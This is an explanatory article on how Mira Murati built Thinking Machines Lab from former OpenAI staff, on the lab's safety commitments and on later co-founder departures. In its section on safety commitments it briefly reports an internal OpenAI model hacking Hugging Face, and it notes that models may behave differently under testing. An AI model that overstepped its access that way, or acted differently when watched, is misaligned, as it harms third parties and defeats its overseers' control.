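# How Mira Murati recruited the Thinking Machines Lab founding team from OpenAI, and what it signalled

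## How did Mira Murati recruit the team after leaving OpenAI?

Mira Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, on 18 February 2025, about five months after resigning as chief technology officer of OpenAI. Its six co-founders are Murati, Barret Zoph, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, all of whom had worked at OpenAI. The wider founding team had about 30 people at the launch, including Alexander Kirillov and Jonathan Lachman, also from OpenAI.

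The lab had no product at that point, so outsiders had to judge it mostly by its people. Several of them had spent years working on methods for making AI models behave well, so it was natural to guess that safety would be a high priority for the lab. How reliable that guess is depends partly on how the team came together and what its members said about joining.

Before joining OpenAI, Murati was a senior product manager on Tesla's Model X and then vice president of product and engineering at Leap Motion, an augmented-reality startup, according to Fortune (2025). She joined OpenAI in June 2018 as vice president of applied AI and partnerships, then became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships in 2020 and chief technology officer in 2022. She led the development of ChatGPT and often appeared in public with Sam Altman, the chief executive. When the board briefly removed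 Altman in November 2023, she was his first interim replacement. By 2024 she had spent years overseeing both researchers and the people who turned research into products, and she probably knew most of the senior technical staff.

### Safety, alignment and post-training

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing harm, through misuse, accident or their own behaviour. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. The press defined alignment more loosely when it covered Murati's hires. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Leaves Rival Firm Anthropic* (2025) defined it as the adherence of AI to humans' interests, and Reuters' *Former OpenAI tech chief Murati launches AI startup* as the encoding of human values into models. Alignment in the narrower sense doesn't cover all of safety, because a model can do exactly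 what its user intends and still cause harm if the user intends harm.

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the data. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant and shapes its behaviour, including which requests it refuses.

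The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kind of answers people prefer. First, people write good responses to a range of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them, which produces a rough assistant.

In the second step the rough assistant writes several answers to the same prompt and people mark which they like better. Developers then fit a separate model, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

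$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two options have equal scores, each is preferred half the time. If one leads by two points, it is preferred about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The third step is reinforcement learning against the reward model. The assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the assistant drifts far from the version produced by the first step. The reward model only approximates what people like, so a system pushed hard enough to raise its score will find answers that score well but that people would dislike.

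RLHF works as a safety technique when human judges reward harmless answers, and is closer to product development when they reward useful and pleasant ones. Companies generally want both from the same training run. Zoph ran OpenAI's post-training team, which McKay described in *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs* as improving the robustness, reliability and safety of models before release. That background could fit someone with a strong interest in safety, but also someone who mainly wanted to build a good assistant.

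### The departures of autumn 2024

Murati announced her resignation on 25 September 2024. In her farewell note, she said she wanted to make time for her own exploration. She also praised colleagues for taking safety research "from the theoretical realm into practical applications", according to Shacknews' *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati is leaving the AI company*. Zoph, then a vice president of research, and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, announced their exits the same day.

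In a note to staff quoted by Fortune (2024), Altman wrote that the three senior leaders had decided to leave "independently of each other and amicably", although their exits within hours of each other looked planned. He added that the timing of Murati's decision made it sensible to handle all three exits together. Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Mira Murati Raising Capital For New AI Startup* reported that Altman had learned of her decision only that morning. Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* described a similarly warm farewell from Zoph, who had joined just before ChatGPT came out and had helped build the post-training team, which he thought he was leaving in good hands.

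Altman explained why they left on the same day, but not where they would go next. Metz resigned in October after two years at OpenAI, the same week McKay reported that Liam Fedus had been appointed to Zoph's old job. Later coverage tends to combine these events into one story. For instance, Storyboard18's *Mira Murati’s thinking machines loses co-founders as senior leaders return to OpenAI* says Murati left to launch the company with Zoph and Metz. That may be true, but reporting from the time is vaguer.

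The first public sign of a company came in mid-October. Reuters' *Former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati to raise capital for new AI* (2024) cited anonymous sources who said Murati was talking to venture capitalists about a startup that would build products on proprietary models. The round could exceed $100 million, though the talks were at an early stage and nobody had settled the figure. It was unclear whether Murati would be chief executive. Silicon UK noted that the sources also said Zoph might get involved, which makes Zoph the first recruit the press linked to the venture.

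Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private technology companies, wrote that investors were already keen at this stage, although people close to Murati saw no clear product vision. Those people did see an effort to recruit top researchers, especially from OpenAI.

Two more future co-founders, Weng and Tulloch, left OpenAI in November. Weng was a vice president of research responsible for safety. The Org's *Andrew Tulloch* dates Tulloch's time at OpenAI from October 2023 to November 2024, and his start as a co-founder to January 2025. Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?* also puts the move in early 2025. By the end of November, all six eventual co-founders had left OpenAI, five of them within about ten weeks. The sixth, Schulman, had left in August for a competitor.

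### From ten hires to thirty

In January 2025, Wired reported the first hires. The most prominent was Lachman, formerly OpenAI's head of special projects. *Mira Murati is assembling AI dream team after OpenAI departure* (Gülen, 2025) put the total at about ten researchers and engineers. They came from OpenAI, the chatbot company Character.AI, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. The startup still had no public name or product.

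The exact joining dates of the others are only partly documented. Contrary Research lists all the co-founders as having joined by January, which is plausible for Metz, who had been available since October. Kirillov's date is less certain. He had joined OpenAI in August 2023, and his personal website, *Alexander Kirillov*, lists the two jobs consecutively without dating the change. He was on the team at the launch, so he had moved by 18 February 2025. At least one member of the founding team came directly from OpenAI. The Org's *Jacob Menick* lists Menick, who had led the GPT-4o mini project, as leaving OpenAI and starting at Thinking Machines in February.

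Schulman drew the most attention of the recruits, and his reasons are the most quoted. He was a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the main architects of ChatGPT. When he left in August 2024, he wrote that he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. He had chosen Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, because he expected to gain new perspectives and work with people deeply engaged in the topics that interested him most.

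Some readers took the move as a criticism of OpenAI. Schulman had tried to prevent that interpretation in the same message, which *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup after brief stint* (Goldman, 2025) quoted at length. "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI," he wrote, adding that company leaders had been very committed to investing in it and that his decision was personal. People leaving a company they co-founded have reasons to be polite, so his denial isn't conclusive, but it does contradict the idea that he left in protest.

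John Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about five months. The company confirmed his exit on 5 February 2025, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said he was sad to see Schulman go but fully supported the decision, according to Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025). Schulman gave no reason at first. He then wrote in a post, which The American Bazaar reproduced, that he had left the week before for another opportunity "that I found extremely compelling" and would share details later. He said leaving had not been easy because he had enjoyed the research environment and liked his colleagues.

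On 6 February Goldman reported, citing two anonymous sources, that Schulman was joining Murati's startup. His role was still unclear, but he was soon helping to build the team by meeting researchers a few blocks from OpenAI's headquarters, sources told The Verge. The Verge described him as head of research, but his title at the launch was chief scientist.

Schulman gave alignment as his reason for joining Anthropic, but not as his reason for leaving it. His phrase "extremely compelling" could refer to the research, the colleagues, the freedom of a new company or the founder's stake. When Reuters covered the launch, it put his August remark about alignment next to his new appointment and described alignment as a key focus for the startup. He may have joined Murati to work on alignment, as a reader of that report would easily conclude, but he made the remark six months earlier to explain his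 move to Anthropic.

The same article by Goldman also named as recruits Christian Gibson, who had worked on OpenAI's supercomputing team, and Mario Saltarelli, who had been an IT manager there for years. Their hiring suggests that Murati was by then preparing to run large computing systems in-house, as a company training its own models must, though it reveals little about her research priorities.

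### The launch and the headcount

Murati announced the company on 18 February 2025, with herself as chief executive, Zoph as chief technology officer and Schulman as chief scientist. In its launch statement, Thinking Machines Lab promised frequent publication and AI systems that would be "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable", and made a short set of safety commitments. It also promoted the team's past work, including ChatGPT, Character.ai and open-source tools such as PyTorch.

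Two widely read news reports that day gave very different counts of how many team members had come from OpenAI. Reuters wrote that roughly two-thirds of about 30 people were former OpenAI employees, and that sources expected more to follow. An earlier version of the Reuters story, *Former OpenAI tech chief Murati’s AI startup comes to light* (Hu and Bajwa), gave a headline figure of 20 hires from OpenAI. *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup* (Goldman, 2025) put the number at "at least seven" of 29 employees.

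The words "at least" matter because Goldman listed only people whose OpenAI jobs she could identify: Schulman, Zoph, Lachman, Weng, Metz, Sam Shleifer and Stephen Roller. Her list is a low minimum. It omits Murati, as well as Tulloch, Menick and Kirillov, whom BGR listed among the lab's notable OpenAI alumni. It also omits Gibson and Saltarelli, whose moves Goldman had reported twelve days earlier.

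One of the seven, Roller, may not belong there, since FutureSearch gives his background as Google DeepMind. Even without him, the names above come to twelve. Outside counts run low partly because OpenAI gives most of its technical employees the same title, "Member of Technical Staff", which FutureSearch points out makes it hard to tell from public sources what someone did there.

*Thinking Machines Lab*, a blog post from Weights & Biases, a company that sells machine-learning tools, goes through the launch list person by person and counts 21 former OpenAI employees out of 29. That is close to the agency's figure, and the two match exactly if the 20 hires exclude Murati and the 21 include her. The best estimate is that two-thirds of the launch team, or slightly more, came from OpenAI. The team's total also changed. FutureSearch refers to a founding team of 42, so later figures for the "founding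 team" may describe a larger group than the one at the launch.

### Why they joined, and on what terms

The recruits said little on record about why they joined. Apart from Schulman's "extremely compelling", the most specific explanation comes from an anonymous former OpenAI employee, who said, "People who like to do research are being forced to do product." Contrary Research offers this remark as the reason Murati's venture appealed to researchers, but doesn't say who the speaker was or whether that person ever joined the lab. It is unclear where the remark first appeared. The Contrary Research profile that repeats it also covers events of January 2026, more than a year after the recruiting began.

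The complaint is still believable. Fortune estimated that OpenAI had grown from about 750 employees in November 2023 to at least 3,500 by the following September, and many of the newcomers had worked at traditional technology companies. A researcher who had joined a small laboratory could reasonably feel that the job had changed. A new company with a lot of money and no product to maintain would have looked attractive.

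The complaint about product work fits oddly with what Murati then announced. Thinking Machines Lab listed the joint design of research and products among its principles, because products keep researchers "grounded in reality". Anyone who joined to get away from product work was joining a company that promised more of it, though perhaps with researchers having a larger say. The complaint is also about how people spend their working days, so it would be a reason to leave OpenAI even for someone with no particular interest in safety.

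Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' financial interests. Directors have wide discretion over how to balance the two, and at this company that discretion is largely Murati's, because her vote on board matters is weighted to give her a majority. The founding shareholders' votes also count 100 times as much as those of ordinary shareholders. Investors therefore had limited means of pushing the lab away from safety work if Murati wanted to pursue it, but staff and co-founders also had few ways to hold her to it.

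By April 2025, two more OpenAI veterans had signed on as advisers, McGrew, who had resigned on the same day as Murati and Zoph, and Alec Radford, a lead researcher at OpenAI. That month the press reported that Murati was seeking $2 billion, which Garfinkle (2025) thought could be the largest seed round (a startup's first major funding) in the technology industry's history. She raised that amount in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, according to Storyboard18. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the other investors included Accel, Nvidia, AMD and Jane Street. The lab had not yet released a product, and the $2 billion was about twenty times the $100 million under discussion the previous October.

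## Who joined, and what did their arrival say about the lab's priorities?

Of the seven best-known recruits, John Schulman and Lilian Weng had led safety or alignment work at OpenAI. Barret Zoph's post-training team did some safety work alongside a lot of product work. The other four had no publicly known role leading safety or alignment work.

| Recruit | Main work before joining | Led safety or alignment work? |
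|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | Reinforcement learning algorithms, RLHF for ChatGPT, alignment research | Yes |
| Lilian Weng | Robotics, applied research, OpenAI's Safety Systems team | Yes |
| Barret Zoph | OpenAI's post-training team | In part |
| Andrew Tulloch | Machine learning systems at Meta and OpenAI | No known role |
| Luke Metz | Research on ChatGPT | No known role |
| Alexander Kirillov | Segment Anything at Meta, voice mode at OpenAI | No known role |
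| Jonathan Lachman | Special projects at OpenAI | No known role |

### Schulman and Weng

Schulman specialises in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. He co-developed the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm and helped lead the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) behind ChatGPT, according to Buteau's *Lessons from John Schulman*.

PPO deals with a practical problem in this kind of training, which is that one overconfident update can wreck what a model has already learned. Suppose the model takes some action, which for a chatbot means choosing the next piece of text. Let $A$ be how much better the action turned out than expected, and let $\rho$ be the updated model's probability of taking that action divided by the old model's. PPO adjusts the model to raise the average of

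$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ within a narrow band around 1. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a common choice, the model gets no extra credit for making a good action more than 20% likelier than it was before the update. Each step therefore stays fairly small.

OpenAI used PPO in the last stage of RLHF, but PPO's formula doesn't depend on what earns the reward. The same algorithm can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, be more entertaining, or play a video game.

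Schulman took formal responsibility for alignment late in his time at OpenAI. He was already leading alignment work on products such as ChatGPT when the company's Superalignment team broke up in May 2024, Futurism reported. That team had worked on long-term threats from superhuman AI, and its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both just left. OpenAI said the work would continue under its research unit and Schulman, whom it named head of alignment science, a new title, according to Gulf News. He held the title for less than three months before moving to Anthropic.

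Weng had a longer record in safety, though she started in robotics. Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026), a Chinese-language account of her career, says she joined OpenAI around 2018 and worked on Dactyl, a robotic hand that learned to manipulate a Rubik's Cube entirely in simulation. The researchers kept varying the simulated conditions so that the system could treat the real world as one more variation.

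From 2021 she led applied AI research, where her team built datasets for evaluating harmful content, classifiers to detect it, and methods for reducing unsafe outputs. In OpenAI's 2022 profile of her, *The power of continuous learning*, the first two hopes she listed for advanced AI were automating repetitive work and speeding up scientific discovery. After the release of GPT-4, she brought the company's scattered safety work together in the Safety Systems team. The team covered model behaviour, safety evaluations, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), content moderation and the infrastructure for safe deployment. It had grown to more than 80 people by the time she left.

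Both of them also sat on the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI's board set up in May 2024 to review the company's safeguards. They were two of the five OpenAI technical and policy experts named as members (OpenAI, 2024), and less than nine months later both were co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab. That's a lot of safety experience for a company of about 30 people, and it is probably the best evidence that the lab would take safety seriously.

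Most of this experience was with existing products, though. Weng's team made models safe enough to release, and Schulman led the longer-term research only briefly.

### The other five

Zoph and Metz had both worked on ChatGPT. TBPN Digest's *Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab with stacked OpenAI alumni team* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, calls them co-creators of ChatGPT. Zoph's post-training work counts partly as safety work, but it's hard to say how much.

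Kirillov's background was in multimodal systems, which handle several kinds of input or output, such as text, images and sound. At Meta he worked on Segment Anything, a model that picks out the objects in an image. He and his colleagues released it with a dataset of 1.1 billion masks, or object outlines. Kirillov writes on his website that at OpenAI he led a multimodal research group working on GPT-4o and Advanced Voice Mode, the feature for spoken conversations with ChatGPT.

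Tulloch had worked at Meta and OpenAI before co-founding the lab, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. His field was machine learning systems, the software for training and running large models efficiently across many chips. A lab needs this whatever it wants its models to do. Lachman's title, head of special projects, gives little idea of what he worked on.

### What the lab said it would build

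The launch statement opened with three criticisms of the field: scientists' understanding of advanced AI lagged behind its capabilities, a few top laboratories held most of the knowledge of how to train it, and people found the systems hard to adapt to their own needs and values. Thinking Machines Lab proposed to close these gaps, and the rest of the statement described how.

The lab put open science first. It planned to publish technical blog posts, papers and code frequently, saying that sharing would help the public and improve its own research culture. It didn't promise to release its models, and Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) noted that wanting to be open doesn't necessarily mean open-source models.

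The lab also wanted to build multimodal systems that collaborate with people, "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems". The word "solely" leaves room for autonomous systems too. Keeping people involved may well make AI safer, since they can notice mistakes, but the lab presented collaboration mainly as a way to make AI useful in more fields. It made a similar case for customization, arguing that existing systems excelled at programming and mathematics but that AI should adapt to every kind of human expertise.

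The lab called model intelligence the "cornerstone" and said it was building models at the frontier of capability in areas like science and programming. It called the quality of its infrastructure "a top priority". Its web page discussed safety near the end, in a part about learning from deployment, after the joint design of research and products. The order of topics on a web page isn't strong evidence of priorities, but the lab also called research productivity "paramount" and multimodality "critical", and used no word that strong about safety.

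The recruits' records fit this plan quite well. Kirillov had multimodal experience, Tulloch had systems experience, and Zoph, Metz and Schulman knew how to turn a raw model into something people could use. Weng was the closest match to the paragraph on safety. The full list of recruits was a better guide to the lab's agenda than the two most associated with safety.

### The three safety commitments

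The lab described its approach to safety as "empirical and iterative", meaning it would combine research with careful real-world testing. It then made three commitments.

The first was to maintain a high safety bar by "preventing misuse of our released models while maximizing users' freedom". These goals conflict in many ordinary cases. A question about toxic chemicals might come from a student or a poisoner, and a model that refuses to answer it refuses both. Any developer has to decide how many legitimate requests to refuse in order to stop one harmful one, and the lab didn't say how many it would refuse.

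Customization makes misuse harder to prevent. A customer who can fine-tune a model, or train it further on chosen data, can use examples that make it refuse less often. The lab would then have to monitor customers' training data as well as their prompts.

The commitment also covers only the misuse of released models. It leaves out accidents and harm from a model's own behaviour, which are the other parts of AI safety. It leaves out unreleased models too, though they can also do damage. In July 2026, an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that, after the hack and other recent disclosures, OpenAI might need to stop and fix severe alignment problems.

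The second commitment was to share best practices and recipes for building safe AI systems with the industry. Weng and Schulman were well placed to do this. Much of what makes post-training work is practical knowledge that companies rarely write down, such as how to instruct the people who rate answers or how to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. A company with few customers also loses less by publishing. But the lab set no schedule and didn't say which recipes it would share, so almost any useful blog post about safety would meet the commitment.

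The third was to speed up outside research on alignment by sharing code, datasets and model specs. A model spec is a written description of how a developer wants its model to behave, which outsiders can test the model against. If a model flatters a user who is plainly wrong, a researcher without the spec can't tell whether the developer intended that or failed to prevent it. With a large dataset of human preferences, a university group can train its own reward model and study where it goes wrong, without paying thousands of people to compare answers.

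This is the most specific of the three commitments, since anyone can check whether the lab has released these things. But it is a promise to help other people do alignment research. The lab didn't promise an alignment team of its own or set aside any computing power for one. Leike had complained when he left OpenAI that his division was "struggling" for computing resources, so safety researchers had a recent reason to care whether a lab set them aside.

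### The premise and the omissions

The commitments reflected the lab's stated belief that safety methods for present-day systems, such as red-teaming and monitoring after release, "provide valuable insights that will extend to future, more capable systems". This is a more modest claim than saying the same methods will be enough. One might expect it from people whose safety experience was mostly with working products.

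There is a decent case for it. Researchers learn a lot from watching real failures, and they can't easily study the failures of a system that nobody has built. RLHF was first used on much simpler systems and later worked for ChatGPT.

The main objection is that red-teaming and monitoring rely on people being able to recognise bad behaviour, and on the model behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere. Both assumptions get weaker as models become more capable. In July 2026 Xerxes, a Google DeepMind employee whom thezvi quotes, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "we cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Xerxes was writing about the field in general. If the claim is right, the lab's premise holds for misuse and everyday errors but is shakier for the risks that worried the Superalignment team.

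The statement also left out capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. By February 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks with such thresholds. Thinking Machines Lab also didn't describe any body with a say over its releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, had reviewed the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of the model's safety evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

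Thinking Machines Lab had no model to apply thresholds to, and a startup on its first day can reasonably leave them for later. But it had announced that it was building frontier models, so it would eventually have to consider them. In July 2026 its website still had the same three commitments, word for word.

Schulman did take a public position on slowing AI down that month. He signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement in which employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list made on 28 July by the software developer akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 names. Schulman's comes first, and at least five others at Thinking Machines signed too.

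His signature is good evidence that he personally worries about losing control of AI progress. It is weaker evidence about the lab's priorities in February 2025, because he signed 17 months later and as an individual. It also doesn't commit the lab to pausing anything.

### How people read the hires

Reuters gave the most favourable reading in its launch report, which called alignment a key focus for the startup. The version published by Business Standard, *Ex-OpenAI tech chief launches AI startup, hires staff from ChatGPT maker*, also said the company wanted to build systems that "encode human values".

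That's a generous interpretation of what the lab wrote. Its statement mentions people's values once, in the complaint that AI systems are difficult to customize to users' "specific needs and values". A model that adapts to each user's values differs from one that reliably respects human values in general, and the two can conflict if a user's values are bad. The word "alignment" appears only once, in the commitment to support outside research. Reuters may have had other grounds for calling alignment a key focus, but it cited only that commitment and the remark Schulman made when he left OpenAI.

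Axios thought the lab stood out for its focus on the interaction between people and AI. It contrasted the lab with Anthropic and Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, which it considered more focused on building AI more powerful than humans. The contrast is odd for anyone who sees those two as the safety-focused companies founded by former OpenAI staff. On Axios's account, Thinking Machines Lab might be safer because it was less focused on superhuman AI, whoever worked there. But the lab had also promised frontier models, so the difference may have been mostly one of emphasis.

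TBPN Digest was the most sceptical. It saw little difference between the lab and Safe Superintelligence or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and questioned whether an impressive team was enough of an advantage when good models were becoming a commodity. It also treated the talk of openness as positioning, because the lab had committed to publishing papers and code but not to open-sourcing its models. Its doubts were more about strategy than safety, but the same suspicion applies to the lab's safety commitments, which were easy to make when the lab had nothing to release.

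Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* listed Schulman's and Weng's departures from OpenAI as part of an exodus of leadership and safety staff, under a heading about crumbling safety leadership. OpenAI did lose a lot of safety expertise in 2024, but that doesn't establish that the two left because it neglected safety, or that they joined Murati because they expected her not to.

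Schulman had explicitly denied leaving OpenAI over a lack of support for alignment research. In her farewell statement in November 2024, Weng said she wanted to start afresh and explore something new after almost seven years, and she expressed pride in her team's work on GPT-4, the voice feature and o1. Huxiu notes that she blamed neither a conflict over safety nor commercial pressure, and concludes that the public record doesn't support describing her exit as a protest. She may have had complaints she kept private, but her statement contains no evidence of them.

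Another, simpler explanation for the hires is that former colleagues are usually the easiest people for a founder to recruit. Any new lab that drew so heavily on OpenAI's senior researchers was fairly likely to hire someone who had worked on safety. A founder who cared only about making a popular assistant would still have wanted Schulman, because he helped develop the RLHF methods that developers use to make assistants popular.

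The hires should have only slightly raised an outside observer's estimate of the chance that safety would be one of the lab's top priorities. Suppose the observer had put that chance at 30%, and thought a lab with that priority was 1.5 times as likely to make these particular hires as a lab without it. The estimate should then have risen to about 39%. For it to reach 63%, the hires would have to be four times as likely, which is hard to believse when there were such good commercial reasons to make them. These numbers are only illustrative, but people who disagree about what the hires signalled are disagreeing about this ratio.

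The recruits' jobs would have been more informative, but the lab disclosed little about them beyond the top three titles. Huxiu points out that the company never published a detailed division of duties among its co-founders, so it isn't clear which product or model team Weng led, if any. By July 2025 the lab was inviting applications in product, core infrastructure and machine learning. It had no separate category for safety, though a safety researcher could have applied under machine learning, which included exploratory research.

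## Which founders left, and what reasons were given?

Four of the six co-founders had left Thinking Machines Lab by the end of July 2026. Zoph, Metz and Weng returned to OpenAI and Tulloch went to Meta, leaving only Murati and Schulman, as Ramesh reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (2026). Nothing in the coverage suggests that any of the four left over safety concerns.

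| Co-founder | Left | Went to | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | Meta | Personal reasons, according to the lab |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI | The lab and OpenAI gave different accounts |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI | No statement reported |
| Lilian Weng | July 2026 | OpenAI | Health |

### Meta's offers and Tulloch's exit

In 2025 Meta tried to buy the lab as well as hire its staff. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) says Murati rejected a reported $1 billion acquisition offer. That figure is strangely low, because investors valued the lab at $12 billion in July 2025. Meta may have made a very low offer, or someone may have confused an offer for the company with Meta's offers to individuals, some of which were reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

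Murati held off Meta's recruiters that summer, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. But in October, Tulloch told colleagues he was leaving for Meta. A spokesperson for the lab confirmed the move and attributed it to personal reasons. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* put the reported offer at up to $1.5 billion over six years, and added that Meta had previously called that figure "ridiculous". Later coverage tends to omit Meta's denial. It is unclear what Tulloch accepted.

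Tulloch didn't stay at Meta for long either. On 9 September 2026, Albergotti reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch was going, having waited until the company launched its Muse models. His reason and plans were unclear. If the package was worth $1.5 billion and paid out evenly over six years, he would have earned about 15% of it in eleven months.

### The exits of January 2026

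On 14 January 2026 Murati wrote on X that the lab had "parted ways" with Zoph, its chief technology officer, and that Soumith Chintala would replace him. About an hour later Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher on the founding team. In a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026), she wrote that the hiring had "been in the works for several weeks".

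Murati was blunter at a company meeting that day, telling staff she had fired Zoph for poor performance and for speaking with competitors, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Woo and Palazzolo's *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*. Metz and Schoenholz resigned by Slack message during the meeting, which reportedly surprised her. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) also cited a report that Murati had told staff of "unethical conduct" by Zoph, and a memo in which Simo told OpenAI's staff that the company did not share the concern.

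Simo's memo also said that Zoph told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that she fired him on the Wednesday. Murati's and Simo's accounts differ, as The Information noted, but they overlap quite a lot. Zoph had been talking to Sam Altman since October about returning, according to *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, a newspaper account of the dispute. If so, Murati's complaint about "speaking with competitors" and Simo's "several weeks" probably refer to the same conversations.

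The companies still disagree about whether Zoph was on his way out anyway, and about how much his performance had to do with it. Each has an obvious interest in its own version, because the company he left would rather have fired him and the one that hired him would rather have won him over.

*Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* also describes an argument over strategy. Two days before the firing, the lab trailed OpenAI and other rivals in releasing products and was struggling to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion. The men who then left had urged Murati to make a deal with another company. Meta had discussed buying the lab, and Murati had developed closer ties with Anthropic's chief executive, but no deal followed. Murati's weighted vote gave her the final say on the board, so colleagues who wanted a sale could try to persuade her or leave.

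The next day, reports emerged that two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving. Four of the five people who left that week went to OpenAI. By the time of the newspaper account, about nine others, out of roughly 100 employees, had also moved to OpenAI or received offers from it. Several investors told The Information that the announcement had completely surprised them.

### Money, computing power and products

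Kahn and Goldman looked for more general causes. Their main source, a former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at the lab, said the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". A young company can offer equity that might one day be worth billions, but OpenAI was already discussing a stock market listing, which would let employees sell their shares much sooner, and Meta's shares already trade publicly.

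Kahn and Goldman infer that access to computing power may also have mattered, but they don't quote anyone who left for that reason. Large AI companies buy so many chips that they get priority from suppliers, and a researcher at a smaller lab may have to wait to run an experiment.

The same former researcher said people inside the lab had been frustrated with its product direction, but thought the lab had since dealt with this. Zoph's new position at OpenAI fits this explanation. He reported to Simo, who runs the product side, and Metz and Schoenholz reported to him, so none of the three worked under OpenAI's head of research. Kahn and Goldman took this as a possible sign that the three wanted to build products and do more applied work than they could at Thinking Machines.

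That is nearly the opposite of the complaint that supposedly drew people to the lab originally, which was that OpenAI made researchers work on products. Both could be true of different people. Simo may also have simply seen a chance to disrupt a competitor's fundraising, as the former researcher suggested, and the reporting line may reflect who made the hires.

Chintala, the new chief technology officer, had come to the lab from Meta and created PyTorch, a widely used open-source tool for building AI models. He is best known for software infrastructure, which the lab had called a top priority at its launch. Zoph's background in post-training included some safety work, so replacing him with Chintala took a little safety experience out of the lab's leadership, though nobody suggested that this was the aim.

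### Thirteen of forty-two

Meta kept hiring from the lab in the spring. By 21 April 2026 it had hired five founding members, according to The Next Web. Three weeks later Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026) reported seven, plus a well-known researcher from outside the founding team. One of the seven was probably Joshua Gross, a software engineer who had helped build Tinker, the lab's fine-tuning product.

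Business Insider also produced the most widely repeated figure for the lab's losses, that 13 of its 42 founding members had left, based on LinkedIn profiles and conversations with four sources. Seven had gone to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to xAI. The 13 included three of the six co-founders (Tulloch, Zoph and Metz) and ten of the other 36 founding members, or about 28%. The group of 42 is larger than the roughly 30 people at the launch.

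The count of 13 dates from 13 May 2026. Huxiu repeated it at the end of July, but Weng had left by then, so the total was at least 14 of the 42, or a third of the team. Rafael Rafailov, a researcher who reportedly moved to Google DeepMind, isn't among the 13 either, since none of them went there. He may not have been one of the 42.

It is less clear whether Kirillov and Lachman left. Neither is named in coverage of the departures, but Business Insider named only four of the 13 people it reported leaving, so they may have left without attracting attention.

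The timing of the spring exits has a fairly ordinary explanation in how startups grant shares. Employees usually receive none until they have worked at the company for a year. Under a common four-year arrangement, they then get a quarter of their grant at once and the rest month by month. Many of the founding team reached the one-year mark in early 2026, and three people familiar with the matter told Business Insider that it was a natural moment to consider other offers.

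One person who left, and who had discussed the offers with colleagues, said some founding members were offered hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and stock over several years. "I got an opportunity that I couldn't turn down," the person said. The lab itself advertised salaries of $350,000 to $475,000 for software engineers.

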